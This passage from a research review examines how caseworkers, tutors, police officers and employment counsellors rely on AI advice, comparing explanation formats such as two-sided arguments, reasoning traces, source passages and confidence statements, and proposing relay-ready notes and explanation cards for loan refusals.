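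These averages combine the effects of right and wrong suggestions. To separate them, the researchers looked at 35 questions that at least some people had seen with a wrong suggestion. They sorted these questions by how well the unaided caseworkers had answered them.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
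| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions. Three in four caseworkers answered these correctly on their own, but only three in ten did when shown a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, where they tripled accuracy. Caseworkers still got almost a third of these questions wrong, even with the correct answer on the screen.

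### How accurate the advice has to be

These figures allow a rough calculation of when advice does more good than harm. Let *a* be the probability that a suggestion is right. A caseworker's expected accuracy is then

*a* × 72.9 + (1 − *a*) × 18.5.

With *a* = 0 this gives 18.5 percent, and each percentage point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.544 points. Caseworker accuracy reaches the unaided 38 percent when *a* = (38 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5), or about 0.36. On this mix of questions, caseworkers using a chatbot that was wrong almost two times in three would be no less accurate on average than they are unaided.

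The same calculation gives (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 0.81, for easy questions and (22.4 − 13.2) ÷ (67.7 − 13.2), or about 0.17, for hard ones. For medium questions it gives 0.56. On an easy question, a right suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one takes away 45, so it takes more than four right suggestions to make up for one wrong one. On a hard question, one right suggestion makes up for nearly five wrong ones.

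A chatbot that was right 85 percent of the time on both easy and hard questions would raise caseworkers' accuracy from 22 to about 60 percent on hard questions, but only from 75 to 77 percent on easy ones. If the chatbot's accuracy on easy questions fell below 81 percent, caseworkers would do better answering those questions without it.

The calculation assumes that *a* is the chatbot's accuracy on the kind of question concerned. A single overall figure could mislead an office whose chatbot makes most of its mistakes on questions that staff find easy. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's past accuracy doesn't affect how people respond to its suggestions. The trial supports this, since caseworkers' agreement with suggestions didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Finally, it assumes that the suggestions are about as convincing as those in the trial, where the researchers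 had picked the most plausible mistakes. Caseworkers might catch less plausible ones more often.

The figures for easy and hard questions need particular caution. The easy group contains only four questions. Gosciak and colleagues also sorted questions by the unaided caseworkers' results, so a question could count as easy or hard partly by chance, because few people answered each one alone. That would exaggerate the harm of wrong suggestions on easy questions and the benefit of right ones on hard questions, so the true break-even points are probably closer together than 0.81 and 0.17.

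An office that wanted to switch off its chatbot for easy questions would also have to know which questions caseworkers find easy. Experts labelled the questions before the trial, and only 61 percent of those they labelled easy were easy for caseworkers.

The calculation weights every wrong answer equally, although a mistake that stops an eligible family from applying does more harm than one that sends a client to fetch an unnecessary document. The trial measured answers to questions and didn't track what happened to clients.

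### Why better chatbots helped less than they could have

Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65 percent on hard questions, though they could have scored 100 percent by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". It appears when the chatbot is about 80 percent accurate and is largest when accuracy is above 90 percent.

Caseworkers said they followed the suggestions about 70 percent of the time, regardless of the chatbot's quality, which largely accounts for the shortfall. With a perfect chatbot, a caseworker is wrong whenever they disagree with it, so someone who agrees three times in four can't score more than 75 percent.

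The trial gives good evidence that caseworkers left right answers unused, but weaker evidence that their accuracy levels off as the chatbot improves. If their habits stayed fixed, their scores would rise in a straight line as the chatbot improved, at the rate of 0.544 points worked out above. Between the middle and top groups of chatbots, scores rose by 3 points, when a straight line would have given about 6. But the middle group had only 17 caseworkers, too few to show that the difference is real.

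Caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is almost no relationship. Each person saw only one chatbot and never learned the right answers, so they had little to judge by. Those who thought more highly of their chatbot scored higher, probably because they followed its advice more often and doing so usually helped. Years of experience made little difference.

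The low correlation is for the chatbot as a whole, so people may still have recognised some individual mistakes. On easy questions, they agreed with 85 percent of right suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they still answered 30 percent of these questions correctly, so they agreed with at most 70 percent of wrong suggestions. Knowing the subject therefore gave some protection, but much less than you would expect from their unaided scores.

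### Which failure is worse, and when

Gosciak and colleagues think that as chatbots improve, staff not using correct advice is a much larger problem than staff following wrong advice. Their figures support this if all errors count equally. Suppose caseworkers answer 100 questions like the 35 in the table, with suggestions that are right 85 percent of the time, roughly the accuracy the researchers found for a real benefits chatbot. The caseworkers would get about 23 questions wrong despite seeing the right answer. Wrong suggestions would add about 3 errors to those they would have made alone.

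But most caseworkers who ignore a right suggestion would have given the same wrong answer without a chatbot, so the client is no worse off. When a caseworker abandons a right answer for a wrong suggestion, the chatbot has made the advice worse, and an agency could reasonably treat that error as more serious. Such errors were rarer here, so the agency would have to count each one as nearly eight of the others for the two totals to be equal.

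Which failure is more likely also depends on the conditions of the work, probably most of all on what information staff can check the advice against. Hotline staff in Allegheny could compare the score with the caller's account. The food-benefit caseworkers had agreed not to look anything up, so they could check a fluent, plausible answer only against their own knowledge. In a real office they could consult a policy manual, if they had the time and a reason to doubt the answer.

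When staff see the advice may also matter. Teams in Douglas County had already formed an opinion when they looked up the score, and then defended that opinion. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before they had finished deliberating, and their decisions improved. The food-benefit caseworkers saw each question and suggestion together, before they had committed to an answer. Asking people to decide first should protect them from bad advice, but it also makes good advice easier to dismiss. None of these studies tested the effect of timing directly, and the settings differ in many other ways.

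Rules can discourage staff from disagreeing with AI advice. In Allegheny, a supervisor who wants to screen out a case with a score of 18 or more must go through an override process. The process makes it harder to ignore a warning about a child in danger, but equally hard to reject a false alarm. Sztandar-Sztanderska studied a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into profiles in *How Context Matters* (2025). She found that policy, organisation, professional standards and the technology all affected how well frontline staff could oversee it. Earlier research had focused on the limits of people's thinking. Training staff to be more sceptical will do little if they have no time to check an answer or get into trouble for rejecting it.

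Telling staff to trust the system less would lead them to follow less wrong advice but also to reject more right advice, and telling them to trust it more would do the reverse. Gosciak and colleagues point out that warnings about a chatbot's limits could make people doubt its right answers as well. They would rather show caseworkers the exact policy passage behind each suggestion so that caseworkers can check it themselves, but they haven't yet tested whether this improves accuracy.

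## Which explanation formats help people detect errors

When the food-benefit caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, most got the question wrong, even when it was one that caseworkers could usually answer alone. Many designers hope that including reasons with suggestions will prevent this. If a chatbot suggests that a client can't deduct her travel costs because she is too young to qualify, a caseworker who knows she is 67 can spot the mistake.

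Experiments have more often found that people who see an AI system's reasons tend to agree with it more, whether it is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the system alone. A second meta-analysis cited in the same paper found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

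Those averages combine many kinds of explanation and many kinds of task, and there are conditions in which explanations do help.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the AI system reached its answer, which can leave the reader no better able to judge it.

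Suppose someone asks a system where Albert Einstein was born, and it answers Ulm. If it also shows an encyclopedia passage that gives Ulm as his birthplace, anyone who trusts the encyclopedia can confirm the answer. Now suppose the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced the classification most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so someone who reads only the highlights will accept the wrong answer.

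Fok and Weld use simple arithmetic to show how checking a system's answers can improve accuracy. In their example, a person who can sort pictures into 1,000 categories with 80 percent accuracy is helped by a system that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the person can always recognise the system's right answers, they can accept those and do the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Even a very poor system therefore helps slightly, although checking it takes time.

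Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together also did better than either alone when people saw just the answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, after the results were public.

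In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. They tested this idea in experiments with 731 people.

Participants had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the exit unaided was hard, the highlighted route reduced overreliance, and accuracy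 rose too.

Presentation also mattered. When Vasconcelos and colleagues gave the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), people had to trace each step onto the maze, and overreliance didn't fall. Paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance, which supports the idea that they were weighing whether checking was worth the effort.

This is good evidence that explanations can help, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can recognise a wall and every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. The reasons given for a loan refusal based on the wrong income figure may be entirely consistent with each other, without revealing the error.

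Many outputs that frontline staff handle are predictions, which nobody can verify when they are made. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications with the same forecast, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. A loan officer could not have learned from any explanation which forecast would turn out wrong. Staff can still check the facts behind a prediction, such as a customer's recorded income, if the explanation shows them.

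### Arguments for and against an answer

People often have to judge an answer they can't check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation with difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

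Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that generates a long piece of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer only;
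- the answer and the full reasoning trace;
- the answer and a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots display;
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards in support of it;
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, with arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a person judged correct that are in fact wrong:

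false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct.

Someone who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 40 percent.

| What people saw | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

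By Palod and colleagues' measure, false trust was lowest in the group that saw two-sided explanations and highest in the group that saw no explanation. Yet they say that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust.

False trust is a ratio, so it can fall while people accept more wrong answers, as long as they accept enough extra right ones. To see whether people caught errors, it is better to count the wrong answers that they rejected. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of right answers that people accepted (called recall) and the share of wrong answers that they caught. This gives

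wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − recall.

For two-sided explanations, this is 2 × 60.4 − 67.7 = 53.1 percent.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

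Palod and colleagues also report directly how many wrong answers people accepted, and their figures are within about a percentage point of those in the last column.

People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted far more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but they caught fewer wrong ones. Reasoning traces had a similar effect. Only two-sided explanations clearly helped people both accept more right answers and catch more wrong ones, although the summaries came close.

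The groups were too small for this result to be certain. Each made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the group given two-sided explanations caught only six or seven more errors than the group given no explanation. If every judgement were independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The observed difference is about that size, so chance could easily have produced it. The 11.5-point gap between two-sided and one-sided explanations is more convincing but still not conclusive.

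The best format also depends on how often the system is right. The break-even calculation for the food-benefit chatbot works here too, if people keep accepting right answers and catching wrong ones at the rates in the table. With one-sided explanations, people judge right answers correctly 7.3 percentage points more often than with two-sided ones, and wrong answers 11.5 points less often. If *a* is the system's accuracy, the two formats give the same overall result when 7.3*a* = 11.5(1 − *a*), which makes *a* about 0.61. With a system that is right 90 percent of the time, people would judge about 72 percent of answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 66 percent with two-sided ones. An agency that measured only overall accuracy could therefore choose the format that is worse at exposing errors, which would be a poor choice if each wrong answer meant a family losing its benefits.

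Prior knowledge seemed to matter too. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64 percent with two-sided explanations and 47 percent with only the answer. Those who said they already knew the answer did better without an explanation (80 percent) than with a two-sided one (62 percent). These subgroups are smaller still, but the figures raise the possibility that arguments against a right answer could make experienced staff doubt it when they would otherwise have accepted it.

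Participants were poor judges of which format helped them. They rated 83 percent of one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI system reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. They rated only 57 percent of reasoning traces as helpful. When they found a trace helpful, they judged 87 percent of the answers to be correct, and their accuracy was 56 percent. Their accuracy was 67 percent when they found the trace unhelpful, which made them more suspicious.

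Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable) from its utility (whether it helps people achieve a goal, such as making accurate decisions). A staff survey about an AI tool's explanations would mostly measure plausibility. To find out whether the explanations help staff catch errors, an organisation would have to include known errors and count how many of them staff reject.

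### More reasons and more agreement

The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were better able to check the advice. All 240 had bought or evaluated used cars, and they used photographs and specifications to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, had assessed each car, and its advice was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants also saw written reasons for the advice.

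The reasons raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. They didn't help people reject wrong advice. People rejected 40.0 percent of it without the reasons and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. When advice is usually right, agreeing with it more often tends to raise people's accuracy, even if they are no better at recognising mistakes. The most accurate group still scored only 67 percent, so its members would have done better by following every piece of advice.

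The experiment also tested a kind of transparency that could easily appear in caseworker software. Some participants saw three verdicts, one based on the photographs, one on the specifications and one on both. Seeing all three made them accept more of the correct advice but reject less of the wrong advice (36 percent instead of 42 percent).

The effect came from cars for which the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they rejected only 25 percent of wrong advice, compared with 37.5 percent when they couldn't. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Seeing the verdicts disagree didn't change what people did, although it might have served as a warning.

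All the verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. Similarly, if a benefits office's software displayed separate verdicts on a client's documents and interview notes, two matching verdicts would look like independent confirmation when they might not be.

Written reasons had a similar effect on people with relevant training. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Both groups had learned beforehand that effective praise recognises a student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 supplied a verdict, and the researchers set its accuracy at 80 percent.

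Text reasons increased overreliance and reduced underreliance. When the advice was wrong, tutors answered 66 percent of cases incorrectly if they saw only the verdict and 75 percent if they also saw text reasons. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's response had no significant effect on either kind of error, perhaps because it directs attention to the case without adding an argument. Neither format significantly improved accuracy, and both increased the time people spent on each case, from 6 or 7 seconds with the verdict alone to 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation.

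Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice in each format, so the figures for any one format are imprecise. The effect still went in the same direction as in the used-car experiment and with the one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study. Across exam problems, car prices and tutoring, written reasons led people to accept more right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones.

### Passages from the source

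If Fok and Weld are right, staff need something to check an answer against, which for a question about rules could be the rule itself. A caseworker can check the chatbot's suggestion against the client's age if the chatbot quotes the passage saying that only older or disabled clients can deduct medical travel. This would take far less time than searching the manual, and explanations helped in the maze experiments when they made checking much faster.

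A quotation is a useful check only if it is genuine and comes from a source the reader has reason to trust. Even then, it can mislead by omission, for example if an exception appears in the next paragraph. It also confirms only what the rule is, not that the system has the right facts about the client.

The evidence on whether people use such passages is encouraging. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims to fact-check. Everyone saw an AI system's true-or-false verdict and could open two documents the system had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

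People used correct verdicts 73 percent of the time and incorrect ones 36 percent of the time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these figures. Participants said they relied on the documents for 68 percent of their decisions, more than on anything else, and 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier question-answering study, in which people clicked on a listed source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In Warren and colleagues' design, the documents opened beside the claim, so people didn't have to leave the page.

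Explanations partly replaced this reading. Of the participants who had no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one. Several of those with an explanation used the documents to find faults in it, as a designer would hope. But someone who reads a summary instead of the source cannot notice where the two differ.

The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every participant had them. Choosing to do more research is also easier than declaring a verdict wrong, and a busy caseworker may not have time for it. The earlier question-answering study found less overreliance when answers listed sources, but few people opened them, so the sources' good reputation may explain most of the reduction.

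Participants in Warren and colleagues' study didn't know where the documents came from, and some tried to guess. A few took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A display for frontline staff should therefore give the source's name and date along with the quoted passage, since people who lack this information may judge the passage by how official it looks.

### Confidence statements and deciding first

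A confidence statement could show staff which answers need checking, though it doesn't help anyone check them. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 63 percent of verdicts that came with high certainty and 47 percent of those with low certainty. The researchers had made high- and low-certainty verdicts equally likely to be right, but participants had no way of knowing this.

Confidence figures are useful only if they are higher when the system is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites several experiments in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong when they had an estimate of how reliable it was in the particular case. But Palod and colleagues cite an older experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy without improving their decisions. Before displaying confidence figures, an office would need to compare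 them with past outcomes in its own cases.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* with 283 online participants, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI system's prediction, with or without an explanation of which facts had counted most, and made a final choice. The system was right 73 percent of the time.

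When the prediction contradicted their first choice, people switched 48 percent of the time when the system was right and 34 percent when it was wrong. They could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some degree, but they still rejected about half of the corrections they needed. Text explanations were the most persuasive. Participants with no experience of AI who saw text switched 77 percent of the time when the system was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell the difference. For experienced participants, the figures were 51 and 37 percent.

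Many participants barely read the explanations. In one round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling people to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed it. They had little reason to read on, because all of them had already chosen the right answer and the AI system's prediction matched it. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the prediction matched their first one.

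Any explanation meant to expose errors is weak when a worker and an AI system make the same mistake, because the worker sees agreement and has no reason to examine the explanation. The Colorado child welfare teams behaved the same way, accepting every risk score that matched their own opinion.

Spillner and colleagues' analysis was exploratory and had no group that skipped the first choice, so it can't show whether deciding first helps. They and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier experiments with mixed results. One found that deciding first improved performance. Another tested several ways of making people think before accepting advice, including deciding first. These methods reduced overreliance but also led people to reject correct advice more often, and participants disliked them. There is a similar trade-off in Spillner and colleagues' data, where people who had spent longer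 on their first choice were less likely to abandon it.

### Police officers and employment counsellors

Most of these experiments used online participants, who have no professional judgement to defend. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested explanations on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and in each one chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places.

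The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which of the two places most would choose. For example, officers would wait near the motorway for cash machine robbers because they expect them to escape that way. The system recommended either the place officers would choose or the other one, sometimes with a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched their professional judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, unexplained recommendations scored 5.26 for trust when they matched and 4.73 when they didn't. Explanations had no significant effect. They raised the score slightly, to 4.98, for recommendations that didn't match, and made no difference for those that did. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

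The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether officers caught errors. Selten and colleagues think the result offers some protection, because officers won't blindly follow a recommendation that seems wrong to them. But officers won't correct a mistake that fits their own bias, and a short explanation is unlikely to change their minds when they wrongly disagree with the system.

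Explanations can also make staff decisions worse. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. A model rated each newly registered person's risk of being unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own, and the researchers later checked who had found work.

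All the counsellors saw the risk level and a score. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw a list of the six factors that contributed most to the prediction, while 77 counsellors at three other centres did not.

The model predicted a higher risk of long-term unemployment for clients with a college education. Counsellors tended to lower the predicted risk for these clients, which suggests they associated a college education with lower risk. Wan and colleagues examined what happened when the list of factors made this difference visible to counsellors.

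Wan and colleagues looked at clients whom the model had rated as high risk. Counsellors who saw the list were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those at the other centres when it didn't mention college education, and a further 10.4 points less accurate when it did. Most of that further drop came from cases in which counsellors changed the prediction. The researchers argue that the list drew counsellors' attention to the one factor they disputed and away from everything else in the file.

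The comparison is fairly careful, because the researchers also identified clients at the other centres whose list would have included education. But they assigned whole job centres to each condition, and with only three centres per condition, differences between the centres could explain part of the result. They also inferred counsellors' beliefs from their decisions instead of asking them. The pandemic began during the experiment and may have changed which people stayed unemployed, so the counsellors' view of education might have worked better in another year.

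The counsellors could see from a list of factors that education had raised the risk, but not why. They had no quick way to check whether the model was right about this, so they could only compare the claim with their own beliefs. Wan and colleagues recommend telling staff how the model was trained and why it might have learned a surprising pattern. They also recommend giving staff feedback on whether the staff member or the model turned out to be right, which the counsellors in the experiment never received.

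### How the formats compare

| Format | What it helps with | Who took part | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for the answer | Accepting right advice, but not catching errors | Online participants and trained tutors | Fairly strong. Three experiments on different tasks point the same way. |
| Arguments for and against the answer | Possibly catching errors while still accepting right answers | High school graduates who mostly couldn't solve the problems | Weak. One experiment had 25 people in each group. |
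| Full reasoning trace | Accepting right answers, but not catching errors | The same high school graduates | Weak, for the same reason. |
| List of factors | Seeing what influenced a prediction, though staff may then reject a right one | Employment counsellors | Moderate for the harm. One field experiment covered six job centres. |
| Highlighting | Checking a complete solution to a hard problem, such as a route through a large maze | Online participants and trained tutors | Good for mazes. Highlighted words had no clear benefit in tutoring. |
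| Passages from the source | Checking facts and rules | Online participants | Good evidence that people read them when they are easy to open, but weak evidence on how many errors this prevents. |
| Confidence statement | Choosing which answers to check, if confidence tracks accuracy | Mostly online participants | Mixed. People also follow confidence figures that carry no information. |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Resisting wrong advice, at the cost of rejecting more right advice | Mostly online participants | Mixed. Experiments disagree about the overall benefit. |

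## Writing outputs that staff can pass on

The experiments on explanation formats study only the person who reads the screen. A banker or caseworker also has to repeat what she read to someone else, usually in fewer words, and answer questions about it. In retelling it, she can easily drop a condition or present an estimate as a fact. Staff therefore need outputs they can shorten without making them false.

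### What the output needs to contain

An output that staff can pass on needs six elements. They follow from the three tasks of relaying, justifying and challenging a decision, and from what bank staff and others have asked for. The studies below test some of these elements separately, but none tests all six together.

| Element | Task it serves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Relay | A recommendation can sound like a final decision. |
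| The main reasons, in the affected person's terms | Justify, and challenge if a reason rests on a wrong fact | People may read a reason as advice about what to change. |
| What could change the result | Relay | It can sound like a promise, and it assumes that the record is correct. |
| How sure the system is | Justify and challenge | People may confuse the risk of an event with the system's confidence in its estimate. |
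| What the system did not consider | Challenge | People may skip it, or assume that adding the missing fact will change the result. |
| The next step | Relay and challenge | Advice to reapply can divert someone from disputing a wrong decision. |

Around 2021, researchers worked with child welfare screeners to design Sibyl, a tool that shows which factors raised or lowered a risk score. The screeners wanted the factors named in plain language. Labels copied from a database are little use to staff who have to say them aloud to a parent.

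In Estonia, unemployment consultants use a system called OTT, which predicts whether a client will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors that influenced the prediction. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop in which five consultants designed better screens for it. Their prototypes gave more detailed feedback and suggestions for helping clients. Consultants already use OTT when choosing measures such as language training or a driving licence. But a factor can predict employment without causing it. If people with driving licences find work sooner, it may be partly because they live in places with more jobs, so a consultant shouldn't present this factor as proof that getting a licence will help.

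Staff also need to know what a probability refers to. If a system gives a customer a 31 percent risk of default and its estimates are accurate, about 69 in 100 borrowers like her would repay. A banker who tells her "the system thinks you won't repay" is therefore wrong.

Readers are most likely to ignore the list of what the system left out. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues that people avoid information they expect to be useless or upsetting. It gives the hypothetical example of someone using an AI financial planner who skips everything marked "limitations" because reading it would make them anxious. This is a position paper without data, but it suggests presenting an omission to staff as a question they can ask. "Do you have income from another job?" is harder to skip than a general warning about incomplete records.

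### One refusal written four ways

The invented customer with a missing second income shows how much the form of an output matters. Suppose her recorded income is $42,000 a year, or $3,500 a month. She pays $1,610 a month towards debts, 46 percent of that income, and started her present job in March. The system estimates a 31 percent risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 25 percent. Her second job, which pays $6,000 a year, isn't in the record.

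| What the banker receives | What she can truthfully tell the customer |
|---|---|
| **Score.** Risk 31%, limit 25%, refused. | "The system estimated a 31 percent risk that you wouldn't repay, and our limit is 25. I don't know what raised the estimate." |
| **Feature list.** Average applicant 14%. Debt relative to income +11, short time in job +5, short credit history +3, no missed payments −2. | "Your debts compared with your income raised the estimate most, followed by your short time in this job. I can't tell you how much either would need to change." |
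| **Fluent rationale.** The applicant has a clean payment record, but her debts are high for her income and her recent job change suggests unstable earnings. Reducing her debts would strengthen a future application. | "The note with the decision mentions your debts and your new job. I can't confirm that those are the system's reasons, or that paying off debt would be enough." |

The figures in the feature list divide up the customer's present score (14 + 11 + 5 + 3 − 2 = 31). They don't predict what her score would be if her circumstances changed. Subtracting the 11 points for debt gives a risk of 20 percent, which would qualify her for the loan. But if she paid off her debts, her new score might not be 20, because the system might also give her short time in the job a different weight.

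The banker can vouch least for the rationale. She can confirm that the customer changed jobs in March, but not that the change affected the score.

A relay-ready note could contain the following:

- **Result:** The automated system refused this application. The underwriting team can change the decision.
- **Main reasons:** Your debt payments of $1,610 a month are 46 percent of your recorded income of $3,500 a month. You have been in your job for less than a year.
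- **What could change it:** The system would have approved a recorded income of $47,000 a year or more, if everything else had stayed the same. New debts or another change of job could alter that.
- **How sure the system is:** It estimates that 31 in 100 borrowers like you would not repay. The bank's limit is 25.
- **Not considered:** Income from any job except your main one.
- **Next step:** Check the income figure with the customer. If it is wrong, send her payslips to the underwriting team before suggesting that she reapply.

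With this note, the banker can truthfully say, "We recorded your income as $42,000, from your main job only. Is that right?" The customer can then mention her second job, which brings her income to $48,000. If the bank counts that income the same way, her total exceeds the $47,000 needed for approval, and she immediately has a reason to dispute the decision.

The note is far longer than a score, and a busy banker won't read all of it out. The income figure and the next step should be easy to find, because the customer would be harmed most if the banker left those out. The note also doesn't justify the 25 percent limit. It helps only if the reasons it gives actually produced the refusal and someone can change the decision.

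### Explanation cards

The sentence about $47,000 is the hardest to get right, because the customer will make plans around it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns she needs $14,000 to get a loan. She decides to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year. In two years she has the money, but she is also older and earns more, and the bank's message covered neither change.

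To rely on her plan, she has to assume that having more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt her and that the advice will still hold after small changes in her age and income. She might also assume that similar applicants would get the same advice, as a banker does whenever he reuses one customer's explanation for the next. With a complicated model, any of these assumptions can be false. Günther and colleagues show a model in which going beyond the suggested change turns an approval back into a refusal.

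An explanation card makes the bank or its software supplier check these assumptions, instead of leaving customers to guess. The supplier builds one in three steps:

1. It generates a counterfactual explanation.
2. It works out how far the facts in that explanation can vary before the approval turns back into a refusal.
3. It puts the limits into a text template that tells the reader what they may and may not conclude.

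Let *f*(*x*) be the score for an applicant with facts *x*, and let *t* be the score needed for approval. The counterfactual *x*<sub>C</sub> satisfies *f*(*x*<sub>C</sub>) ≥ *t*. It is stable if it lies inside a region, with lower limits *l* and upper limits *u*, where *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* for every *x*. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no such region around either itself or the applicant's present facts gives no reliable information about how the model treats other cases. A flexible enough model could approve that exact combination of facts and refuse others very close to it.

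One example card is based on a German credit dataset and a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no tests. The tests on the path to an approval provide the limits that the card needs. The card's advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. A change in her housing wouldn't affect the advice, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old.

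A banker could repeat most of this card. The odd condition about the checking account is worth including because no customer would guess that opening an account could lead the system to refuse her a loan, and a banker who learns of it may ask whether the rule makes sense. But the explanation that the system refused the applicant "because you do not have savings" is too strong. The calculation shows only that savings would have changed the result, and other changes might have done so too. The card's limits also apply only to the present model, so the bank could invalidate the advice by replacing the model or raising the score needed for approval.

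A second card explains a heart disease prediction to a doctor using SHAP, a common method for producing feature lists like the one in the loan example. SHAP takes the difference between a patient's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Günther and colleagues give an example in which SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, although making this patient older would lower the predicted risk. The contributions of other inputs also change with age. Their card adds two dotted lines to the chart to show how much the prediction could change. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the chart to tell a patient how age affects the result.

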